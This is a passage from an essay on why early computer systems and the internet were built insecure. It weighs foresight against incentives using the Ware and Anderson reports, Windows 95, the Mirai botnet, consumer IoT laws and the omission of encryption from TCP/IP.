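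Default-deny can also shut out good uses, as it did when AT&T decided what customers could attach to their telephones. Assange (2000), the future founder of WikiLeaks, made this complaint about the Ware report on a security mailing list, calling it a scheme for automatically crushing any creativity that nobody had authorised or foreseen. The complaint is fair when the maker controls permission, but it is much weaker for the imaginary box, whose owner can approve a program the maker did not foresee. Owners with that power will sometimes approve the wrong program.

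People have known the principles but have not followed them all. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder’s 1975 Design Principles* reports that least privilege and separation of privilege became staples of security practice, whereas simplicity and complete mediation "failed to thrive". The last two are close to what Anderson required of his monitor. They may be impractical for large products, or they may be practical but few people have wanted to pay for them.

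### Imagining misuse in advance

Designers can narrow some of these gaps by looking for misuse systematically before release. elspood, a security engineer who has attacked and defended software for a living since 2000, describes one method in *Security Mindset* (2022), a post for people working on AI safety. Software teams often plan their work as "user stories", short statements of something a user wants to do. For every user story, elspood has asked teams to write at least three "abuser stories", each describing a way someone could misuse the new feature.

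Suppose the user story is that a customer orders goods from a website. In one of elspood's abuser stories, the customer orders 2^64 + 1 items. A program that stores the quantity in 64 binary digits can count only to 2^64 − 1, after which it may start again from zero, so it might treat this as an order for one item. In another, the customer tries to pay minus $100 to see whether the site gives a refund. In a third, the customer types program code into the order details in case the site runs it. Developers can think of all three before anyone has been attacked, by asking what the program will do with a value that is too large, has the wrong sign or is of the wrong kind.

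elspood found it difficult to teach most engineers to think this way, but had much better results when a team had one or two people who were good at it. The post also concedes that engineers often need to see many examples of a flaw before they recognise the proper fix, and cites cross-site scripting, a way of planting hostile code in web pages. Abuser stories have a further limit, which is that they start from a user story. They work well for an order form, whose purpose everyone knows, and less well for a product whose customers will find their own purposes.

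Ware's part-by-part inspection avoids that difficulty because it starts from the machine. Anderson avoided it by assuming that the attacker could write any program and then asking which protections would still work. The Defense Science Board wanted the computer to test itself by attempting illegal operations. These methods can all reveal flaws, but none can show that no flaws remain. Anderson pointed out that when a team hired to break into a system fails, the owner still does not know whether the system is secure.

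Someone applying elspood's method to the open mail relay today could quickly write down that a stranger might send ten thousand advertisements through it, because they have already received such advertisements.

### Hindsight and false alarms

The main objection to this view is that the surviving documents make foresight look far more reliable than it was. People still read Ware because so much of what he warned about happened, and nobody rereads the warnings that came to nothing. To judge whether a designer in 1967 should have acted, we would need every warning the designer could have heard at the time, including the bad ones.

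Ware's own paper illustrates the problem. It lists weak passwords and unprotected memory alongside radio waves leaking from the circuits, signals straying between neighbouring wires, and the impressions that typing leaves on a printer's ribbon and roller. Ware declined to rank these dangers, saying that nobody could know beforehand how serious each would be. Probably few businesses lost much through stolen printer ribbons, but a reader who took the whole list equally seriously would have paid to guard against that too.

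Warnings also take little effort to give, while the builder has to pay for the precautions. A company that escapes attack makes no news, and people forget a false alarm within a few years, but they remember which specialists foresaw a real disaster and which dismissed it. This gives specialists a further reason to warn of everything, preferably in vague terms, since a prediction that a new product will have security flaws is almost certain to come true. Some security specialists guard against this by ignoring any claimed flaw until someone has demonstrated a working attack.

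A sensible builder might ignore good warnings. Suppose that specialists issue 100 warnings, that five of them come true at a cost of $1 million each, and that guarding against any one of them costs $100,000. Heeding them all would cost $10 million and prevent $5 million in losses. The builder does better to heed none, but will look negligent after each of the five losses.

The usual reply is that the early documents named whole classes of flaw and general remedies for them, which changes the calculation. Suppose one general measure costs $1 million and stops 60 of the 100 dangers, including three of the five real ones. It saves $3 million, and the builder does not have to guess which dangers are real. Confining each program to its own memory is such a measure, since it works against spies, vandals and careless programmers. It was also cheaper than it looks because, as the Defense Science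 Board noted, a shared computer needed some of these features to work at all.

The documents also meet the demand for a demonstration. Anderson, like Saltzer and Schroeder, reported that testers had succeeded in every known attempt to break into a system. He called patching futile, and could point to a repaired system that testers had already broken into again. *Ware to Start?* recommends the 1970 report as the starting point for university courses in computer security. It describes the report's account of the problems as still valid some 30 years later, which suggests that the report was more than a list of random alarms.

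Still, a successful break-in shows that an attack is possible, not that anyone will attempt one. Anderson warned that customers installed new versions of their operating systems without question, so an enemy could use an update to plant a secret way in, but he admitted there was no evidence that anyone had done this. He wrote that commercial manufacturers had dismissed deliberate attack as unrealistic for most of their customers. They may well have been right about the customers they had in 1972.

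The agreement between the documents is weaker evidence than it seems, because they came from a small circle of people who were among the best informed in the field but were not independent of one another. Ware's task force included both Anderson and Saltzer. Edward Glaser led its technical panel and later chaired the panel behind Anderson's study, and Saltzer and Schroeder credited him with suggesting default-deny in 1965.

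The view that early insecurity was avoidable fails for open systems, because the remedy was not ready. Ware's task force thought that nobody could yet secure a machine that anyone might use over ordinary lines, which is roughly what the internet later offered. Anderson planned to develop a prototype by 1978 for about $8 million. Until then, owners could protect their systems only by keeping users and machines apart, which Anderson estimated would cost the Air Force alone about $100 million a year.

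The reply largely succeeds for shared computers with a known set of users. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that in 1975 many of the most widely used commercial systems, including IBM's Disk Operating System, did nothing to stop a determined user from reading everything stored on the machine. They also named several systems that let an owner decide who could use each file. One of these was ADEPT, which ran on a standard IBM computer. Weissman explained in *Security Controls In The ADEPT 50 Time Sharing System* that its designers set out to keep the security code separate from the rest so that people could scrutinise it. Since some designers already knew how to build such controls, the makers of the unprotected systems must have had another reason for leaving them out. Many of their buyers may have had no use for them.

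## The view that incentives decide, whatever is understood

Some makers of shared computers in the 1970s left out protections that other designers already knew how to build. People who think incentives decide whether a product is secure cite cases like this. They argue that a company secures its product if leaving it insecure would cost the company more than securing it, and otherwise does not, however well its engineers understand the danger.

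The best-known statement of this view is *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson. He began with disputed withdrawals from cash machines. In America, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security.

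Banks in all four countries could learn about the same frauds, so a difference in understanding probably doesn't explain the result. The comparison wasn't controlled, though, and the countries' banks and criminals also differed in other ways. Anderson (2012) recalled in *Security Economics* that the spending figures had puzzled him for years, until the economist Hal Varian suggested that this was a case of moral hazard, in which people take less care because somebody else bears the loss.

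### Why a sensible company might ship an insecure product

Anderson explained much of the software industry's behaviour by **network effects**, which make a product more valuable to each user as more people use it. Software also costs a great deal to develop and almost nothing to copy, and customers find it expensive to switch to a competitor. Markets like this tend to end up with one dominant company, so arriving early is extremely important. Anderson thought this led to the attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". Anderson considered the attitude rational in many such markets, though critics blamed it on Bill Gates's character.

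To win, a company also has to attract the programmers who write applications for its system. Customers preferred PCs to Macs partly because PCs ran more software, and programmers wrote for the PC because they expected it to outsell the Mac. Compulsory security rules make a programmer's job harder, so a company that wants to attract programmers has a reason to leave the rules out and let users deal with the consequences.

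For this reason, Ross Anderson doubted that anyone would soon sell a mainstream system with the small, testable security mechanism that James Anderson had recommended in 1972. He still thought large systems badly needed one, and to show why, he imagined a version of Windows with a million bugs, each of which would take an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. Defenders who test for 10 million hours find about 10,000, or 1 percent of the total, so they have almost certainly missed the attacker's bug. (Anderson gave 100,000 bugs and 10 percent, but his own assumptions lead to these lower figures, which strengthen his case.) Testers could find all the bugs in a small enough mechanism, but the mechanism would make applications harder to write.

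Much of the harm from insecure computers also falls on people who neither made nor bought them. In early 2000, attackers took over many computers and used them to flood prominent websites with traffic. Varian observed that people might happily pay $100 to protect their own computer but would hardly pay $1 to stop it from being used against Amazon. Anderson and Moore later compared insecure machines to air pollution. In 2012, Anderson reported that the operators of one network of hijacked computers had sent about a third of the world's spam in 2010 and earned about $3.5 million from it, while fighting spam cost the world about $1 billion. He put the damage at roughly $100 for every dollar they earned.

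Even buyers who would pay for their own protection may be unable to recognise it. Anderson borrowed an example from the economist George Akerlof. Suppose a town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers who expect even odds of getting a good car will offer $2,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so only bad cars are for sale, and once buyers notice this the price falls to $1,000. A software company that spends heavily on security is in the same position as the owner of a good car. If buyers cannot tell that its product is more secure, they will not pay more for it.

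Independent testing could help, depending on who hires the tester. Under its older scheme, the US government evaluated products that it meant to rely on. Under the later international scheme, the Common Criteria, the maker chose and paid the laboratory, so the maker had a reason to look for a lenient one. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed evaluations under this scheme and found none of them satisfactory.

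Governments don't always want secure products. Anderson imagined an American intelligence agency that discovers a flaw in Windows. It could tell Microsoft and protect 250 million Americans, or keep quiet and spy on 500 million Europeans and Japanese. Governments have restricted the export of encryption for similar reasons.

Most of this argument rests on economic theory, and the cash machines are its only real comparison. *Security Mindset* adds a little support from practice. In it, elspood reported that the most reliable predictor of how many security defects an organisation produced was how strongly its leaders supported security, including through rewards and penalties. One company threatened to dismiss any developer who marked a security defect as closed without fixing it. elspood also noted that the retailer TJX suffered one of the largest data breaches in history and paid millions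 of dollars in fines, but its share price soon recovered. These are one practitioner's observations, and leaders who support security may also hire better engineers.

### A worked example

A small calculation can show how these pressures combine. The numbers are only illustrative, and the costs could be in millions of dollars.

A company is about to release a product. Securing it now would cost *c* = 2, including the cost of delay. The company thinks there is a probability *p* = 0.05 that the product will become widely used. If it doesn't, nobody will attack it. If it does, attackers will cause harm of *H* = 100 before the company retrofits protection at a cost of *R* = 10. The company bears only a share *s* = 0.1 of the harm, perhaps through lawsuits and lost customers.

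If the company waits, it can expect to pay

*p*(*R* + *sH*) = 0.05 × (10 + 0.1 × 100) = 1

This is less than 2, so the company postpones security. But society bears all of the harm, so waiting costs society

*p*(*R* + *H*) = 0.05 × (10 + 100) = 5.5

Society would therefore prefer the company to spend the 2 now. If the product's chance of success, *p*, is 0.5 instead, waiting will cost the company 10, so it will secure the product out of self-interest. The company will spend the money now only if *p* is above 0.1, whereas society would want it to do so if *p* is above about 0.02. When *p* is between those two figures, a well-informed company will wait, which benefits its owners at everyone else's expense.

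Understanding affects the calculation through *p* and *H*. Engineers who don't expect their product to become popular will underestimate *p*, and those who can't imagine the attacks will underestimate *H*. Liability affects the calculation through *s*. The table shows several variations of the example, in all of which securing the product early still costs 2.

| Change to the example | Expected cost to the company of waiting | What the company does |
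|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | Postpones |
| Chance of success is 0.5 | 10 | Secures the product now |
| Company bears 40 percent of the harm | 2.5 | Secures the product now |
| Company bears all the harm, but expects it to be only 10 | 1 | Postpones |
| Company bears no harm and never retrofits | 0 | Postpones, however likely success is |

In the fourth case, the company is fully liable but still postpones security because it has underestimated the harm. This is a problem for the view that incentives decide the matter whatever is understood. The last case is a problem for the view that security waits for understanding, because nothing the company could learn about the danger would change its decision.

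The example keeps the cost of delay fixed, which leaves out an important part of Anderson's argument. In a race for the market, delay costs more when there is more to win. If success is worth 200 to the company, and arriving late reduces its chance of success from 50 to 45 percent, the delay alone costs 10, which cancels out what the company would have saved by acting early. So the expectation of success, which ought to make a company careful, may also make it hurry.

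Medical devices show that the costs are also hard to estimate in practice. In *On the Technical Debt of Medical Device Security*, Fu (2016) described the later consequences of early design decisions as a debt that the industry was now repaying. Malware infected one drug-mixing machine running a version of Windows XP, then spread to other such machines during the repair. Fu had also helped show that an attacker could wirelessly turn off an implanted defibrillator's life-saving shocks, yet he and his colleagues concluded that patients who needed a wireless device were far safer with one than without. If a company had held back such a device until it was secure, patients would have died because of the delay.

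### Windows 95 and the 2002 memo

Windows 95 let any program alter any file on the computer, including the operating system's own files. Second Thoughts' *We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security* compares Windows 95 with the AI agents that companies are now racing to release, and traces its openness to MS-DOS, Microsoft's operating system of the early 1980s. Programs written for MS-DOS had unrestricted access to the machine's data, and developers had come to rely on that. Restricting that access would have broken thousands of programs used by millions of people.

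Microsoft and the makers of antivirus software instead blocked one trick at a time. Early viruses added their code to the end of a legitimate program, so antivirus software looked for program files that had grown longer. The Chernobyl virus avoided this check by hiding its code in unused gaps in the middle of a file. By one estimate it infected 60 million computers.

Microsoft solved the underlying problem by moving its customers to a different operating system, Windows NT, which had access controls. The move took until the 2000s, when Windows XP, which was based on NT, became common. The first version of NT went on sale in 1993, although Second Thoughts presents NT as Microsoft's answer to the faults of Windows 95. Microsoft was therefore already selling a system with access controls when it released Windows 95, so the company can't have lacked the knowledge. NT did need more memory, which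 was expensive at the time. Its controls also achieved less than they could have because, as Anderson noted, most applications ran with administrator privileges.

The worked example predicts the wrong decision for Microsoft in 1995, when the company could hardly have doubted that its next version of Windows would be widely used. If we set *p* at 0.95 and keep the other values, waiting costs the company 19 and securing the product costs 2, so it should have secured the product. The obvious explanation is that by 1995 security cost Microsoft far more than 2, because it would have lost the programs that made people buy Windows. The original example better fits Microsoft's decision in the early 1980s, when it was cheap to restrict programs but few people could have known how many machines would come to depend on the result.

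Microsoft publicly changed its policy on 15 January 2002, when Gates sent every employee a memo titled "Trustworthy computing". The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed it in full. Gates wrote that the company had made its products attractive by adding features, and that when features and security conflicted in future, "we need to choose security". His reasons were largely commercial. Microsoft was about to stake its future on .NET, a new platform for online services, and Gates thought people would be unwilling or unable to use it unless they could trust it. He also mentioned the terrorist attacks of September 2001 and that year's computer viruses.

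Gates illustrated the new priorities with a change to the email program Outlook that kept viruses from spreading by email. The Register wrote scornfully that it had taken "years of grinding public humiliation" to get Microsoft to stop Outlook from launching malicious attachments automatically. According to CRN's *Gates Calls For New Focus On Security*, Microsoft had previously maintained that very tight security made software harder to use, and that attackers targeted its products because they were popular.

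Microsoft did spend money on the new policy. USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, a slide that cites the New York Times, says that 7,000 of its programmers would stop development for February 2002 to get security training. If they all stopped for the whole month, that would be almost 600 years of work. The company also wrote a standard procedure for developing secure software, the Security Development Lifecycle. Michael Howard, who worked on it, recalled in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of trustworthy computing* (2022) that other product teams often complained it was designed too much around Windows.

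It is harder to say how much safer this made anyone. Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) warned within days of the memo that progress towards trustworthiness is difficult to measure, unlike progress on speed or features. Counting reported flaws doesn't solve this, since people report more when they look harder. The early signs were poor. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through Windows machines, and *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, gives its initial doubling time as nine minutes. By 2012, experts inside and outside the company thought Windows had become significantly harder to compromise, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing*. Their agreement is some evidence of improvement, but it doesn't show how much came from the programme and how much from the move to NT, which Microsoft had begun years earlier.

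### Mirai and its list of passwords

Mirai was a program that took over cameras, video recorders, home routers and other devices connected to the internet, and used them to attack other people's systems. It contacted internet addresses at random, looking for devices that accepted remote logins. When it found one, it tried ten username and password pairs from a list of 62, most of them factory defaults. If a login worked, Mirai reported the device to a server, and a second program logged in and installed a copy of Mirai, which began searching for more devices.

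The passwords were easy to guess. Antonakakis and colleagues traced "123456" to one maker's cameras, "00000000" to Panasonic printers and "1111" to Xerox printers. Mirai infected almost 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours in August 2016, then held steady at 200,000 to 300,000. It peaked at 600,000 in late November, after some operators had begun exploiting a flaw in home routers, so factory passwords don't explain the whole peak. In September its operators hit the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs with one of the largest floods of traffic then on record. In October they attacked Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and disrupted Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter.

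People had long known about this danger. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015) mentions that by 1994 someone had described it in an online discussion of Silicon Graphics workstations, which left some accounts without a password. The company heard about it and did nothing for years, until a computer emergency centre published a warning. In Softpedia's *Six Million Vulnerable Embedded Network Devices Connected to the Internet*, researchers who had scanned 130 million addresses warned that somebody could build a large network of hijacked machines from such devices alone.

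A much bigger scan followed in 2010. For *A Quantitative Analysis of the Insecurity of Embedded Network Devices*, Cui and Stolfo imitated the least sophisticated attacker they could imagine, who could only look up factory passwords and try them. They got complete control of 540,435 devices, almost 14 percent of those they tested. Of the roughly 102,000 they tracked, more than 96 percent were still open four months later. In 2012 an anonymous researcher took over 420,000 devices by trying logins such as "admin" with the password "admin", and used them to survey the internet, according to SecurityWeek's *Security Researcher Built Sketchy 420k Node Botnet to Conduct "Internet Census"*.

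The remedies were equally well known, and cheap. On 24 June 2013 the US government's computer emergency team, US-CERT, issued public alert *TA13-175A*. The full text, CISA's *Risks of Default Passwords on the Internet*, advised makers to give each device its own password, perhaps printed on the case, or to make the owner choose a new one at first use. Some makers already did this. Cui and Stolfo had found a video-conferencing unit whose default password was its serial number, and the alert named router software that required a new password.

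By October 2016, a competent camera maker could have known about the attack, its likely scale and the remedy. The camera makers were in something like the last row of the table. *The Internet of Physical AI Agents* (Morabito and Tatipamula, 2026) notes that many such devices had software that nobody could update, so their makers had no retrofit to pay for. Almost none of the harm fell on the makers or their customers. Half of Mirai's targets were in the United States, while Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam had about 40 percent of the infected devices. Most infected devices sent out so little data while searching for others to infect that their owners may never have noticed.

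In November 2016, the attack on home routers cut off customers of Deutsche Telekom, the German telephone company. The routers could receive automatic updates, and the company soon repaired them. It had the technical means to do so, which many camera makers lacked, but it also had an incentive, because its own customers had lost service.

### Laws on connected devices

The 2025 roadmap *Large-Scale (Semi-)Automated Security Assessment of Consumer IoT Devices* found that manufacturers had "hardly any incentive" to invest in more secure devices, and pointed to legislation as one way to change that. British law has required makers to meet basic security requirements since 29 April 2024, as Carla V explains in *Smart devices* for the country's National Cyber Security Centre. Makers may not supply devices with shared or easily guessed default passwords, and they must tell the public how to report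 a security flaw and how long the device will receive updates. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The law penalizes a few specific faults but doesn't make anyone pay for the damage a hijacked camera does. The penalties affect a maker's calculation in a similar way to liability for that damage, as long as the maker expects to be caught. InterTradeIreland's *Understanding the UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act* notes that makers declare their own compliance and that no outside body has to test the product first.

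Early compliance was patchy. SafeShark, a company with a commercial interest in the subject, checked makers' websites at about the time the law took effect. According to Vigilance Security Magazine's *SafeShark exposes alarming non compliance rates in connected consumer devices*, 41 percent explained how to report a flaw, and only a quarter of product pages gave an end date for security updates. These figures concern paperwork and don't cover passwords. *Cyber security of consumer IoT*, the British government's own survey of manufacturers, warned against generalising from its findings because it was so difficult to map the market and reach companies.

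Other governments have followed. *Cyber security standards for consumer smart devices* (Pascoe, Cheung and Tjeuw, 2026) reports that similar rules are now in effect in Australia, though awareness of them is mixed. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers many more products, including software. As adopted in 2024, it requires makers, from September 2026, to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, but most of its other requirements apply only from December 2027, so it is too early to look for their effect.

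The most encouraging evidence comes from the Netherlands, where van Harten, Hernández Gañán and colleagues (2026), in *Am I Just Dumb?*, chose six devices from Amazon's best-seller lists in January 2025, including a camera, a doorbell and a printer, and could not find a shared factory password on any of them. These results do not establish that the British law was responsible, because six popular devices are a small sample, the researchers had no earlier devices to compare them with, and cheap, obscure brands may be worse. Eight years of bad publicity since Mirai could also explain the improvement, but publicity alone had not been enough by December 2023, when CISA (2023), the US cybersecurity agency, was still urging manufacturers to get rid of default passwords.

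### Do buyers have to understand the danger first?

Someone who believes that security has to wait for understanding can accept nearly all of this and reply that incentives themselves depend on what people understand. Customers can punish a company only for faults they know about. In the worked example, the company's share of the harm includes the customers it loses, so when buyers learn what can go wrong, *s* rises and the company acts. Microsoft's history seems to fit. *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy*, published by the company, says that Gates wrote the memo in response to prominent attacks, including the worms Code Red and Nimda and the "I Love You" virus. On this account, the attacks taught the public what insecure software could do, the public began to want security, and Microsoft then provided it.

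But some buyers had learned this earlier. In *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative* (Swoyer, 2002), Dan Kusnetzky of the research firm IDC said that Microsoft's users had been complaining loudly "for quite some time", and was surprised that the company was only now hearing them. Anderson's account of switching costs suggests that Microsoft could ignore them because a business whose programs all ran on Windows could not easily leave. By 2002 Microsoft wanted these customers to adopt .NET, which they were free to refuse. Both changes happened at about the same time, so the memo can't show which of them mattered more.

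The reply is weaker for connected devices, because most of the harm fell on people other than the owners. A camera owner in Brazil who fully understood Mirai would have gained little by paying extra for a camera that could not attack an American website. Varian's remark about the $1 applies to well-informed buyers as much as to uninformed ones.

Buyers who want to protect themselves can't always tell whether they have succeeded. Van Harten and colleagues gave 28 people the usual official advice to change the default password, and watched each of them try to follow it on three devices. In 33 of the 84 attempts, they found no password setting at all. In 50, they found the password for their online account with the maker, which is not the password the advice refers to, and in 49 of those 50 they concluded that they had followed the advice. Only one attempt reached a password on the device itself,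 and that password was already unique to the device. These people had been told about the danger and were trying to act on it. If they could not tell whether a device in front of them was protected, they are unlikely to be able to tell in a shop.

The reply is stronger when applied to lawmakers. Britain's ban on shared passwords took effect about thirty years after the complaint about Silicon Graphics and more than seven years after Mirai, and a legislature could hardly have written such a specific rule before the fault was widely known. A more general rule requires less knowledge. An American bank had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless it could show that the customer was wrong, and nobody needed to foresee how thieves would rob cash machines to write that rule.

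## Were the dangers of open networks known in time?

The Defense Department's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), paid for the ARPANET, a network that let researchers at American universities and military sites use one another's computers. In 1968 ARPA hired the engineering firm BBN to build the IMPs that directed the network's traffic, and the network began operating the next year, according to DARPA's *ARPANET* (2025). Like the internet now, it divided messages into chunks called packets.

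TCP/IP is the set of rules that joins separate networks into the internet. Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn designed it for the agency in the 1970s, and every computer on the ARPANET had to adopt it on 1 January 1983. Each packet carries the addresses of its sender and destination. The receiving computer uses numbers in the packets to put them in order and detect any that are missing. The rules provided no encryption, so anyone who handled a packet could read it, and no check that the sender's address was genuine.

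The 1983 switch to TCP/IP, which affected a few hundred computers, was probably the last time anybody could order the whole network to change at once. By 1988, when the Morris worm struck, nobody had that authority. A warning before 1983 therefore came in time if it was specific and somebody had a remedy.

### Warnings on the ARPANET

The earliest warning came before the ARPANET was built. Baran (1964), in *On Distributed Communications*, designed a military network on the assumption that spies were already inside it, and aimed to make information too expensive to be worth stealing. Keyed In's *Edges and Ends* (2022) explains that the sender's equipment would encrypt a message's contents and only the recipient's would decrypt them, while a second, cheaper layer of encryption would protect the addresses on each link. Baran wanted to encrypt trivial messages too, because otherwise a spy could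 find the important ones by looking for encryption. The ARPANET's military backers promoted his design, but the civilians who built the network had little use for encryption and left it out for simplicity.

In January 1972, at a seminar at the University of Colorado, computer scientists debated whether the network should identify its users. Peter Denning, who took part, told Xconomy that he wanted to know who was trying to log in to his computers and couldn't tell from the packets. Most people in the room opposed "caller ID" because they thought users had a right to be anonymous. This account relies on Denning's memory 47 years later. If it is accurate, the opponents had considered the danger and decided that anonymity mattered more.

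Denning believes that many of today's attacks would fail if we knew who had started them. That seems too hopeful. Mirai launched its attacks from cameras it had taken over, so a network that identified the cameras' owners would have led investigators to people who hadn't started the attacks.

The best of the early warnings, *The Stockings Were Hung by the Chimney with Care* (Metcalfe, 1973), appeared in December 1973 and listed three weaknesses. Administrators were used to machines that an intruder had to reach in person, so they still tolerated passwords such as a user's initials or "ZXCVBNM", a row of neighbouring keys. Anyone could telephone a TIP, an IMP with dial-in lines, and use the network without giving a name, and the phone numbers circulated freely. Some people also enjoyed breaking into systems, although everyone knew it was easy. In the preceding weeks, intruders had crashed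 at least two major computers, and two high school students in Los Angeles had obtained the password that gave full control of a third. Metcalfe suspected that the number of violations was larger than anyone knew, and growing.

The memo, RFC 602, went to the people who ran the network's computers. It described attacks that had already happened and faults that its readers could repair on their own machines. But Metcalfe was writing about break-ins to individual computers and did not discuss eavesdropping or forged addresses.

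At least one operator took precautions without needing a warning. Peter Kirstein connected University College London to the ARPANET in 1973, and worried that the authorities in Britain and the United States would accuse him of letting people misuse their computers. From the beginning he required a password at his gateway, even from people who dialled in by telephone. In a memoir quoted in *Nobody cared about security* (Rosenthal, 2018), Kirstein described this as the first password on the ARPANET and recalled no breach over his link in the 15 years he ran it. American administrators also knew about passwords, but Kirstein was unusual in expecting to be blamed for other people's conduct.

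### Encryption for the military

Eavesdropping also worried people early on. The Defense Department was paying for most of the internet research, and its engineers worried that foreign governments might read messages or alter them on the way. Kent (2013), who was there at the time, made this point in *politics and the ietf* after someone on an internet engineering mailing list suggested that security had hardly mattered when the internet was a project among friendly researchers.

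BBN responded with an encryption device called the Private Line Interface. The historian Bradley Fidler told Xconomy that design work began in 1973 and that the system was operational by 1976. Fidler and Quinn DuPont wrote its history in *Edge Cryptography and the Codevelopment of Computer Networks and Cybersecurity* (2017). Yost explains in *Computer Security, Part 2* that the device sat between a computer and the network. It encrypted outgoing messages and decrypted incoming ones, so military users could send secrets over the lines they shared with universities without imposing anything on the universities. The short connection between the device and its computer remained exposed.

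Later in the 1970s BBN and the agency built a more advanced version that worked with TCP/IP. It also dealt with a problem that grows quickly with the size of a network, which is how to distribute keys. With the encryption of the time, two computers that wanted to exchange secrets first needed a key that nobody else had. If *n* computers all want to talk to one another, they need

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

keys. That is 666 keys for 37 computers, but 499,500 for a thousand. BBN's system used a central computer to hand out keys, so each machine needed to share a permanent key only with the centre. An army can run such a centre and order everyone to trust it. Nobody could do that for a network of independent universities, companies and foreign governments.

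Some of this history may still be secret. *Formerly classified secure NCP and TCP systems* (Gilmore, 2020) quotes a message in which the engineer Karl Auerbach recalled working on a system that carried information at several levels of secrecy over TCP a few years before the 1983 switch. He added that the agencies involved had never made clear how much he could say about it.

In 1983 the Defense Department decided that the growing ARPANET was a security risk and moved its own computers to a separate network. Fidler concludes that many people were working on security, but that the classified advances never came at a time when they could influence the civilian internet.

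Ware's task force had similarly concluded in 1970 that people could protect shared computers for a closed group but not for an open one. Kent adds that the military devices did not spread partly because the Defense Department distrusted encryption that ran as ordinary software. Its engineers put encryption in separate boxes instead, which few companies and no households would have wanted to buy.

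### Cerf's reasons

Cerf and Kahn considered building encryption into TCP/IP. *A Flaw In The Design* (Timberg, 2015), a newspaper history based on interviews with the founders, reports that they gave up the idea in the late 1970s. Encryption took so much computing power that it would probably have required expensive new hardware, and they did not know how to distribute the keys safely.

Public-key encryption was about to solve much of the second problem. It gives each user a pair of keys, one to publish and one to keep secret, so two strangers can communicate privately without first sharing a secret key. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, and a practical method, RSA, followed in 1977. In the South China Morning Post's *The internet was born with two major flaws*, Cerf said that by then he had been working on the project for five years and wanted to see whether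 it worked. He said stopping to add the new encryption would have delayed him, "and so we didn't."

He has given different answers about whether this was a mistake. He told Timberg that he still wished he and Kahn had been able to include encryption from the start. In the South China Morning Post, he doubted that it would have been a good idea even in hindsight, because most early users were students who would have lost their keys and locked themselves out. The second answer is about whether people would have used the network, which better technology alone would not have changed. This makes the two answers hard to reconcile by saying that he wishes encryption had been feasible but believes it was not.

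Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins, agreed with Cerf's decision and thought the internet would not have succeeded as it did if it had required encryption. Timberg mentions a related fear among experts that another set of rules would have become dominant if TCP/IP had been too demanding. Ross Anderson's point about races for the market applies here to a government research project. The fear can't be tested, but it was reasonable because several other groups were building their own networks in the 1970s.

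Cerf's reasons are good ones for leaving out compulsory encryption, but they don't explain why he and Kahn didn't reserve a place for it. The two men could have made encryption optional, much as Lindberg later asked only that mail software be able to restrict relaying. Engineers defined optional encryption for internet packets, called IPsec, in the 1990s. By then many organisations had installed firewalls, which inspect traffic and block some of it, and devices that rewrite packets' addresses so that several computers can share one. David Reed, who had worked on the early protocols, complained in a passage reprinted by Boing Boing (2002) that IPsec had arrived too late because it worked badly with firewalls and these devices.

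### The part played by the National Security Agency

Other participants blame the government. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, had reasons both to promote encryption and to restrict it. *NSA’s Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) describes how the agency began helping to secure private communications in the 1960s and 1970s, sought control over that work from the 1980s, and fought over encryption exports in the 1990s.

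Reed made the most serious accusation. He wrote that he and others from computer security research had tried to make the internet secure from the start, but that the NSA had warned DARPA against putting any security mechanisms into TCP/IP. Reed qualified this with "I am told", so it is hearsay. It is also hard to reconcile with Kent's account, since DARPA was then paying BBN to build encryption for TCP/IP. Both accounts could be true if, as Cerf told Timberg, the NSA was enthusiastic about secure networks for military use but had serious reservations about encryption on public or commercial ones.

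In the mid-1970s, while at Stanford, Cerf was also working on a classified NSA project to build a secure internet. "At the time I couldn't share that with my friends," he recalled in remarks that Slashdot's *TCP/IP Might Have Been Secure From the Start* reproduces. Leyden (2014), in *Vint Cerf wanted to make internet secure from the start*, concluded that the NSA had been a barrier to standard encryption from the beginning. That is a fair description of the secrecy, but the classified tools would still have needed hardware and a way to distribute keys, both problems that Cerf himself had cited.

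Clark recalls that much of the designers' early advice about security came from the NSA, whose specialists thought that each computer should protect itself and that the network should protect only itself. They did not trust a network to guard the computers attached to it, so its job was to deliver everything, including attacks. They also cared most about keeping secrets, and argued only for protections that a skilled and determined enemy could not defeat. Civilian users later cared more about keeping their systems working, and many of their attackers would give up if an attack took too much effort. By his account, the designers consulted the leading experts of the day and got good advice, but it was suited to users with different needs.

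The evidence of official pressure is stronger after about 1980. American law treated encryption as a munition, so a company needed a licence to export software that contained it or even had a place to plug it in. Rosenthal, who worked on software at the time, argues that a network with built-in encryption would have had to stay inside the United States, and the ARPANET had reached Norway and Britain by 1973. In the mid-1980s, the makers of Berkeley Unix and similar systems removed encryption from the versions they exported. The designers of the X Window System, which displays programs on a screen across a network, asked lawyers at MIT whether they could include strong authentication. The lawyers advised that this would put the whole system under export control.

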